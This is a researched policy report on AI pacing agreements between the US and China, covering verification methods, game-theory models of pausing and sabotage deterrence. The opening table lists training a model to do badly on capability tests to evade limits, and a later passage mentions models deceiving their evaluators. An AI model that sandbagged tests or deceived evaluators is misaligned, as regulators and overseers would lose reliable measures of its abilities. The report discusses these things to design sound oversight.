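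| What the limit measures | Example of a rule | How a company could get round it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of computing power | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Pay a customer to generate training data with the company's own model | Ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data |
| Age of the models used in AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Describe the research as ordinary programming | Auditors review what the models are working on |
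| Capability | A ceiling on a combined index of test scores | Train the model to do badly on the tests | Secret tests, and retraining the model to bring out hidden skills |
| Risk | At most a 1% chance per month that a company's AI takes over | Put pressure on the assessors | Average the estimates of several independent assessors |

The rules on computing power and on the age of models limit what goes into AI research. Inspectors can check them without judging how dangerous a system is, which makes them attractive to countries that distrust each other. But companies will look for ways to get more capability from the inputs they may still use. A company could save up training data before the rule took effect, or make its remaining experiments more efficient. A limit set as a share of computing power also loosens as a company's total grows. If the rules let a company use 5% of its computing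 power to make models more capable, and its total tripled, it could do three times as much of that work without breaking any rule.

Much research makes a model both safer and more capable, so a company could count capability research toward its safety share. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would require the company to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that did capability research as part of its safety share would then fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might keep their best methods out of safety work to protect them, which would make the results less relevant to the strongest models. The group suggests starting the share at about 5% and raising it later. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic recently directed about 6% of its research computing power to safety, so a 25% share would be a big change.

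A waiting period could also fail because companies improve their models continually. Amodei's wording covers a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. If a company made ten small upgrades, each too minor to count, its researchers might never have to wait. A treaty would need to compare each version with the last one that went through a waiting period, not with the version before it.

Limits on measured results deal with some of these tricks but depend on more judgement. The AI Futures Project's example limit is a 1% risk for each company in each month. The group assumes three companies and eighteen months between AI that writes all the code and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, so the total risk would be about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), compared with the 75% it assumes for a race at full speed. It calls this limit enormously high, and offers it as an example of what the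 United States might achieve while staying ahead of a China that didn't slow down. Few governments would sign a treaty with that limit, and whether a company met a lower one would depend on whose risk estimate was used.

### How much time would pacing buy?

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay of pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research, and its next AI model will use whatever researchers discover in the meantime.

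A waiting period does better because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept to the rule throughout. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

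In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays are this small because researchers go on working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

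Amodei's proposed wait would add about four months on these estimates, compared with the extra year or two he spoke of in September. A longer wait would add more, and he would let an agency extend it. The nine-month rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research the most, which is also when an extra month is most useful. Fixed shares of computing power would add much of their time earlier, while the models are weaker and less useful for safety research.

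A short pause has benefits besides the delay. Anthropic fixed thousands of security problems during its six-week pause, which matters because a stolen model is dangerous regardless of when the next one arrives. Companies that practise a short pause may also find it easier to manage a long one.

### Does slowing only postpone the problem?

People who want a ban object that pacing only delays the same outcome. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an uncontrollable system, six waits of 14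 days would delay it by 84 days, and he calls even that optimistic.

Amodei replies that researchers could use the time to study today's models. Postponing a danger reduces it if people learn to deal with it in the meantime, so the dispute is about how long that will take. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious. Washington would then try hard to negotiate, and research would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed.

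Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everybody. An agreement that removed Chinese competition would meet one of his objections, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He hasn't said whether those reasons alone would lead him to oppose a pause.

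A slowdown could also backfire if the agreement collapsed. Companies could turn the large numbers of chips it had kept away from AI research to that work all at once, and progress might then be faster than if nobody had slowed. Because of this risk, the AI Futures Project proposes that the parties be able to destroy one another's computing power. An agreement that steered chips towards serving customers would have the same weakness, since the owners could switch them back to research.

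### Whose lead would it protect?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, objects to who is writing the rules. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic by requiring competitors to adopt practices it already has, and expects that Anthropic would revise the proposals if they hindered the company.

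In the November outline, Amodei now calls for binding law, would let states pass stricter rules, and says that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued. Anthropic's lobbying fits less well with that position. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), says the only federal bill the company has backed was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make legislation on his principles one of his top priorities, and whether Anthropic spends money supporting a strong bill will show how serious that promise is.

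Who gained from a speed limit would depend on its details. A rule that let every company use 5% of its computing power for capability research would favour the largest companies. A waiting period would mainly hold back the company with the strongest new model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Anthropic would be among the first to lose from a waiting period, though it would lose less if only companies with approved evaluators could train frontier models.

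The problem is harder between countries. Amodei wants the United States to tighten controls on chips, smuggling and distillation. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. To Beijing, this looks like a request to accept limits after falling further behind. Even an equal slowdown would help the leader keep its position. If China is seven months behind and both countries halve their speed, China would need fourteen months to reach the current American level.

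A more secure lead over China might make Washington more willing to slow down, but it gives China no reason to sign an agreement. Washington could make a better offer by relaxing the chip controls in stages as China accepted limits, or by letting Chinese companies advance to an agreed level before the speed limit applied to them. Either concession would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

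His timetable also conflicts with his warning. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without people, and he put a dangerous swarm of agents only 6 to 12 months away. Limits negotiated after three to five years of widening the lead would come too late for either. He wants to start with agreements on biological weapons and testing, which could come sooner, but a speed limit is the only one on his list aimed at the danger he describes as closest. The Institute for Progress, which is less sure that slowing down is wise, recommends using the existing dialogue between the United States and China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth now and prepare ways of checking compliance, so that the two governments would have something to use if they changed their minds.

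## Which of these agreements could be checked?

Cold War negotiators agreed to limits that each side could check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed on-site inspections, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, neither figure came from a technical expert, because each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after the treaty.

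The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a 1972 agreement that capped launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could photograph and count. Aaron Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that treaties from SALT to New START, the most recent one, also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. But the 1972 agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries added more in the following years.

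Governments could leave the most dangerous activity out of an AI agreement because it is hard to observe. They could also cap something they can count, such as chips, while the danger grows through something they can't count, such as better algorithms.

### What inspectors would have to find out

Suppose an agreement barred a company from releasing a model until it passed a test for biological dangers. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company ran the test on the same model it released. They would also have to confirm that the company's data centres weren't running another, untested model, and that it had no large data centre they didn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking compliance with most rules on large-scale AI consists of these same tasks. The hardest of them determines how difficult an agreement is to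 enforce.

A halt would require all of this worldwide, and MIRI's version would also require inspectors to watch research. Checking a non-proliferation agreement mainly requires knowing who holds chips and model weights. Checking a safety standard mainly requires knowing whether the tests were genuine and whether the company's controls work. A speed limit requires knowing how a company divides its computing power or which models do its research. Members of a joint project could have their own scientists inside it, but they would still have to check that nobody outside it was training models.

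### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track because they depend on TSMC's factories and on only three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They assess only whether this is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would also have to let foreigners track the AI chips it makes itself.

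Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others to smaller companies or owners it couldn't identify. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for about 15% of all the chips, though Epoch AI did not look for smaller sites.

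Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with the power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about ten megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that public researchers can find most sites of at least this size if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They base this threshold on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

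Even so, satellites couldn't enforce a strict halt. Ten thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under three days, and the draft would require states to declare clusters about 600 times smaller than that. Inspectors would have to rely on declarations, sales records and informants to find the clusters that satellites missed. But if every new chip went to a registered site, governments would need to search for unregistered chips only once, when the agreement began.

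Inspectors could already visit a declared site, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. An early survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that such visits could begin as soon as governments granted access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates these visits as ready for use, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

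Less intrusive methods exist for American chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspections, which intrude on the owner mainly during setup, and locating a chip by timing its signals, which doesn't intrude at all but which export officials don't yet use. The paper suggests that export controls are a good place to test methods for later agreements. Testing would be easier there than under a treaty, because a company that wants to import chips has more reason to accept checks than a government that already owns its chips.

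### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector could count every chip and still not know what the chips are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is doing without special tools.

One solution is for the company to log every job its chips do and for inspectors to check the log by rerunning a random sample on machines that both sides trust. This used to be difficult because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest log might not match the second run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a finished model's answers exactly on most Nvidia systems if the company also records details such as how many requests it was processing at once. This does not slow the company's system.

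Random checks take little work because the number needed barely depends on the size of the log. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the log contained a million entries or a billion.

Inspectors must also check that the log is complete. They can estimate how much work a site could have done, for instance from its power use, and compare this with the log. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the log accounted for 96% of them, the rest would amount to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than half the limit in the MIRI draft. The unexplained work would exceed that limit after three months, or after about a week at a site with 100,000 chips and the same percentage gap. A cap as low as the one in the MIRI draft therefore needs far more precise records than a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

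Baker and colleagues discuss several kinds of equipment that could supply these records: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other may have designed, and owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. External devices could be added to existing chips, though the most thorough versions would require new hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so the parties wouldn't have to agree on which chips inside the cluster to trust.

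Inspectors could check a halt with a simpler method, because companies could keep running existing models. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could still answer customers' questions, which takes little communication with other groups, but many groups together could not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

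Most of this equipment is still experimental. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. They thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor in a sealed case beside each chip, in under two years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about the overall task. It finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could check rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

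The verification projects so far are tiny compared with a frontier training run. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures. The companies involved have an interest in presenting the problem as solvable.

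Inspectors can already use confidential computing, in which a chip runs only approved code and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. A government could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights, and the company would not see the questions. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic, and an article in Lawfare argues that the approach could work at scale today. The Oxford group says that it is available now, at a limited scale, for work that isn't very sensitive. Protecting the most sensitive work from another state would take serious investment in data centre security.

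### Asking people

Employees often know things that no sensor can detect. Governments could give whistleblowers secure channels and reward them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that countries also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. International inspectors could interview staff, as they already can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

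These methods require no new technology. Baker and colleagues say the methods' main weakness is that nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A company needs a large staff to build a frontier model, so at least one employee may well reveal a violation. A small research group is less likely to include an informant, and an employee who reports a military project could face prison in either country.

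Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, which he calls the key step for checking any promise to slow down. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. They could see things that chip records don't show, such as which model the researchers are using and whether managers ignore a warning. They could not rule out a secret project elsewhere. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and some banks have government supervisors on site.

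Policy analyst Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep some power to remove material from their reports. Sinha also reports David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Choosing an evaluator would be even harder under an international agreement, since neither Washington nor Beijing would readily trust one from the other country.

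In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that China's current rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but give independent evaluators no continuing role inside the laboratories. A framework from a Chinese standards committee asks developers to check safety during training and mentions the danger of models deceiving their evaluators, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. American federal law doesn't require permanent evaluators either.

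### Why research, weights, alignment and speed are harder to check

Large data centres are easy to see, but the other things that an agreement might restrict leave much less evidence.

Research needs far fewer chips than training does. According to a study Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. He suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs for methods that nobody had published or declared before the ban, which would catch some forbidden research when someone tried to use it.

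Scher lists 28 methods for checking a research ban, from interviews to having an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations. He guesses, with low confidence, that making the research illegal would cut research effort to 1–10% of its present level, since most scientists and investors obey the law. A ban would be easiest to check while human experts still do the work, because there are perhaps tens of thousands of them and they can be questioned. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project may need only chips. Governments could monitor those AI systems more closely than they could reasonably monitor people, but only if they knew about the chips running them.

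A ban on publishing model weights would be easy to check. Theft is harder to detect, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Inspectors can judge how well a company protects its weights but can't prove that nobody has copied them. Scher doubts that corporate security could stop a determined state from stealing them.

Inspectors could show that a company ran an agreed alignment test on the right model and reported the true score. Baker and colleagues stress that this is a separate problem from determining whether the score means the model is safe.

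The speed of self-improvement is probably the hardest to measure. Sinha says that Amodei offers SALT as the model for a speed limit, and replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where a model is developing its successor looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, but they would still need an agreed way to measure the speed. A waiting period avoids this problem because inspectors would only need to find out which model is doing the research. Amodo hopes its tools will be able to prove, among other things, that a given set of chips is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests.

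### How the goals compare

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access inspectors need. Some, such as satellite images, need little or no cooperation from the country being watched. Others, such as visits by inspectors, need its permission, and a third group needs rules about the chips themselves. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the studies above.

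| Goal | What inspectors must observe | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on large training runs | Nearly all large clusters, and what each one does | Visits possible now; reliable monitoring of chip use needs years of work | High, in many countries |
| Ban on research | Experiments, code and the work of thousands of people | Interviews and whistleblower programmes now; most other methods need development | Very high |
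| Pacing through limits on inputs | How a company uses its chips, and which models do its research | Evaluators could start now; technical proof needs years of work | High, but in few companies |
| Pacing through a limit on the rate of progress | How fast AI is improving AI | No agreed measure | High |
| Non-proliferation of chips | Where chips are and who uses them | Mostly possible now for new chips | Moderate |
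| Non-proliferation of weights | Whether anyone has published or copied a model | Publication is easy to see; theft is not | Low for publication, high for theft |
| Safety standards | Whether tests are genuine and controls work | Possible now with access; weak where the tests are weak | Moderate to high |
| Red lines on uses | What users and governments do with AI | Mostly investigation afterwards | Depends on the use |
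| Red lines on behaviours | What a model would do in any situation | No method can prove this | Moderate |
| Joint project | The project's own work, and training elsewhere | Easy inside the project; as for a halt outside it | High outside the project |

Rules on new chips and published weights are the easiest to check, and they mainly address misuse. Rules on what companies do in their own laboratories address loss of control more directly, but checking them requires access that no government now has in a rival country. If negotiators banned only what they could already detect, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did, they would probably end up with a non-proliferation agreement.

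### What checking gives away

Better checks tend to reveal more secrets. War on the Rocks' essay on arms control compares missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory that may contain valuable trade secrets. Partly for this reason, the treaty that bans biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system.

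An AI data centre resembles both, because it is large and easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence for the armed forces. Records of their use could show a rival how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where it would run short. The rival could also store those records and learn more from them later with better AI. The essay recommends equipment that releases only the answer the treaty requires and lets the inspected side see everything released. Nobody has yet shown that such equipment would be secure against a state.

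The essay also considers a modest agreement that might be worth this cost. Under it, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about every training run above a set size, and a joint office would compare these notices with chip records. Neither country would have to limit what it builds. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to warn its rival.

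The AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that the US and Chinese governments agreed on in September 2026 have no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

That month, two participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published their own proposals. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the two countries to let only humans launch AI-assisted cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. In nuclear diplomacy "safeguards" usually means inspections by the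 IAEA, but none of these measures would involve inspectors. A country under attack could hardly tell whether a person or a machine had given the order, so these promises would rest mostly on trust.

Some Chinese scholars are working on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with authors from both countries, discusses how the two sides could develop methods that both would trust, since neither is likely to accept equipment that only the other has examined. Nuclear testing offers a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the two countries' 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force.

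## Would governments sign such an agreement and keep to it?

Many critics of limits on AI think no government would gain by signing an agreement. After the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's head had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work for the Future of Life Institute.

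### When pausing pays

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two evenly matched states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth 10 to a state, and losing is worth −10. A state that races alone wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is 0. Racing also brings a risk of catastrophe, such as a loss of control, which would be worth −100 to each state no matter who caused it. A 5% risk therefore lowers each state's expected payoff by 5. If both pause, each gets 0.

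The table shows what one state can expect under three assumptions about the risk.

| What the two states do | Risk of 5% with one racer, 12% with two | Risk of 15% and 22% | Risk of 15% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
| Both race | 0 − 12 = −12 | 0 − 22 = −22 | 0 − 30 = −30 |

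With risks of 5% and 12%, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, racing yields 5 rather than 0, and if the rival races, it yields −12 rather than −15. Both states therefore race and end up with −12, although both would prefer a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Lee applies the term to the United States and China.

With risks of 15% and 22%, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too, since 0 is better than −5. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, since −22 is better than −25. Each state will therefore pause only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. With these numbers, pausing is better if a state thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is this kind of situation, which it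 calls a trust dilemma.

With risks of 15% and 30%, both states pause even if they don't trust each other, because a second racer makes a catastrophe so much more likely that a state would rather lose the race than join it.

A state gains by breaking a joint pause only if the risk of racing alone is below 10%, the value of winning divided by the cost of a catastrophe. If its rival is already racing, it gains by joining only if its own entry adds less than ten percentage points to the risk. People who think a pause is hopeless and people who think it is rational may therefore accept the same reasoning but estimate the risk differently. Governments could too. If Washington thought the risk of racing alone was 5% and Beijing thought it was 15%, Washington would race whatever Beijing did.

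### The Leuven model

Roussel and colleagues put the same trade-off into a fuller model, in which four things can vary:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of winning safely. It can be greater than 1, because a catastrophe may be worse than winning is good.
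- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence, and when.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state moves faster if it races than if it pauses, but that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A state that pauses and wins runs no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51% of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disasters on that scale.

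The model has four possible outcomes. Three match the columns of the table above: both states race ("Preemption"), each pauses only if it trusts the other ("Trust"), or both pause ("Safe Harmony"). The fourth, "Subversion", arises only between unequal rivals. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind it races to overtake.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to three sizes of lead. It assumes low uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, and gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning.

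| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | What happens in between | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | Each pauses only if it trusts the other | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | Each pauses only if it trusts the other | 4.3 |
| 88% | 1.4 | The leader pauses and the other races | 3.6 |

A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to stop and the state behind it less willing. With no lead, each state would join a pause if the harm from a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times the value of winning. For the weaker state, the threshold rises to 2.8 in the second row and 3.6 in the third, because a state that expects to lose gains more by cutting corners. In the second row, racing against a leader that has paused raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 27% to 62%.

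This raises a problem for Amodei's plan to widen the American lead first and negotiate limits with China later. Sinha applied the model to that plan in The New Indian Express and concluded that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than having fewer chips, makes a rival in China's position stop.

Restraint becomes easier if winning matters less or success is less certain. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states could agree to pause once a catastrophe would be 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times. If uncertainty about success doubles, both would pause without needing to trust each other once a catastrophe would be 2.2 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 8.9 times, because neither is confident that a sprint would succeed.

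The model leaves out a good deal, since each state decides only once and both put the same cost on a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would shrink the room for a moratorium, and they note that a president facing an election may not reason as a nation would. They also expect that a state could find it rational to pause for a time and then race, once extra safety was worth less to it than beating its rival. The temptation to cheat on an agreement would therefore be strongest near the end of a pause. Even when both states pause in the model, one still wins, only more slowly and safely, so the results support careful development more than they support a ban lasting decades.

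### What each kind of agreement would change

Safety standards and pacing would lower the risk percentages in the first table. That helps states that are going to race anyway, but it also makes racing more attractive. If better safeguards cut the risks from 15% and 22% to 5% and 12%, two states that could have trusted each other to pause would now race. This is a reason to oppose standards only if a pause was otherwise likely.

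A joint project would narrow the difference between winning and losing, because its members would share the benefits. Suppose winning were worth only 4 and losing only −4, with risks still at 5% and 12%. Racing against a paused rival would then yield −1, which is worse than the 0 from pausing as well. Pausing while the rival raced would yield −9, which is better than the −12 from racing too. Both states would pause, even though neither had become safer or more trusting. An agreement that gave the losing side cheap access to the winner's models would also narrow the difference.

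Non-proliferation would keep the race to two countries but do little to change what they gain from racing. Based on the second table, China would probably be less willing to join a pause if non-proliferation also held it back.

Two states would agree to a halt and keep to it only if both believed the risk was high, or if inspections gave each enough confidence that the other was complying. A conditional treaty suits governments that disagree about the present danger. Two states that would race at a risk of 5% could agree now to pause if evidence later put the risk at 15%. Red lines on particular uses, such as designing biological weapons, would reduce misuse but do little to change the race.

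### Making cheating a bad bet

The simplest punishment for breaking an agreement is for the other side to resume racing. With risks of 5% and 12%, a state that secretly races while its rival pauses expects a payoff of 5, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement. If inspectors catch it early enough for the rival to resume, both race and its expected payoff falls to −12. Keeping the agreement is therefore better if the chance of catching a cheat in time is above about 29% (5 ÷ 17), so inspectors could miss most violations without making cheating worthwhile. This assumes that the rival can catch up once it resumes, which may not hold if AI systems are improving themselves quickly.

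Sanctions would penalise racing. In the same example, any penalty worth more than 5, half the value of winning, would make racing alone a losing choice. Sanctions have a mixed record against states that want a decisive weapon. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after years under sanctions, but North Korea built its weapons despite them. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs once a government believes its survival is at stake. If they are right, sanctions could discipline companies and smaller states but would do little to restrain the United States or China.

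Countries can also act against companies directly. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls on every government to license frontier developers, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute and co-wrote the Leuven paper.

Pressure on non-signatories has worked best where staying out left a country worse off than joining. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the UN now belongs. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold chips from countries outside it and offer access to models to those that join. However, the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals were fairly cheap,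 while a country that gave up frontier AI would have only the substitutes that members chose to provide.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, AI risk researcher David Manheim (2026) proposes that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than they gained by it. He suggests that a future superintelligence could enforce this without any new institution, because it would have learned about the agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them. If it didn't share those ideas, Manheim argues, building it would have been foolish anyway.

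The proposal costs almost nothing and needs no inspectors, but it would work only on governments that took the threat seriously. In the example above, racing alone would stop being worthwhile only if a state thought its own superintelligence would more likely than not deny it the prize. A government that expected its engineers to make the system loyal would not be deterred, and such a government is also the most likely to race. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally".

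### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a threat that needs no agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack the power stations and cooling systems it depends on, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They want governments to state clearly what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid striking by mistake.

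Roussel and colleagues list this scheme among the mechanisms that might bring two states to a joint pause. In the example, sabotage would remove the prize of 10 and waste whatever the state had invested. If a wrecked project meant a loss of 5 for its owner, the threat of sabotage would make racing alone unattractive as long as sabotage succeeded more than half the time.

Critics object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. To stop a rival's AI project, a government would have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate that the rival's models were about to become decisive. Satellites could do little to confirm such an estimate. A developer could also keep copies of its weights in several places, so an attack might only delay it. Each side would therefore have a reason to hide and disperse its projects, which would make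 inspections harder.

The threat could also start the war it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could end in American defeat, in a conflict that might turn nuclear, or in AI winning. A norm that allows sabotage makes such a conflict more likely if either side misjudges how close the other is. The threat also does nothing about an accident in a project that rivals have decided to tolerate, as they tolerated OpenAI's in July 2026.

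### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international limits on AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off", according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Sixty signatories, including China, endorsed a statement there calling for AI to be safe, open and ethical, but the United States and Britain did not. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That month he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

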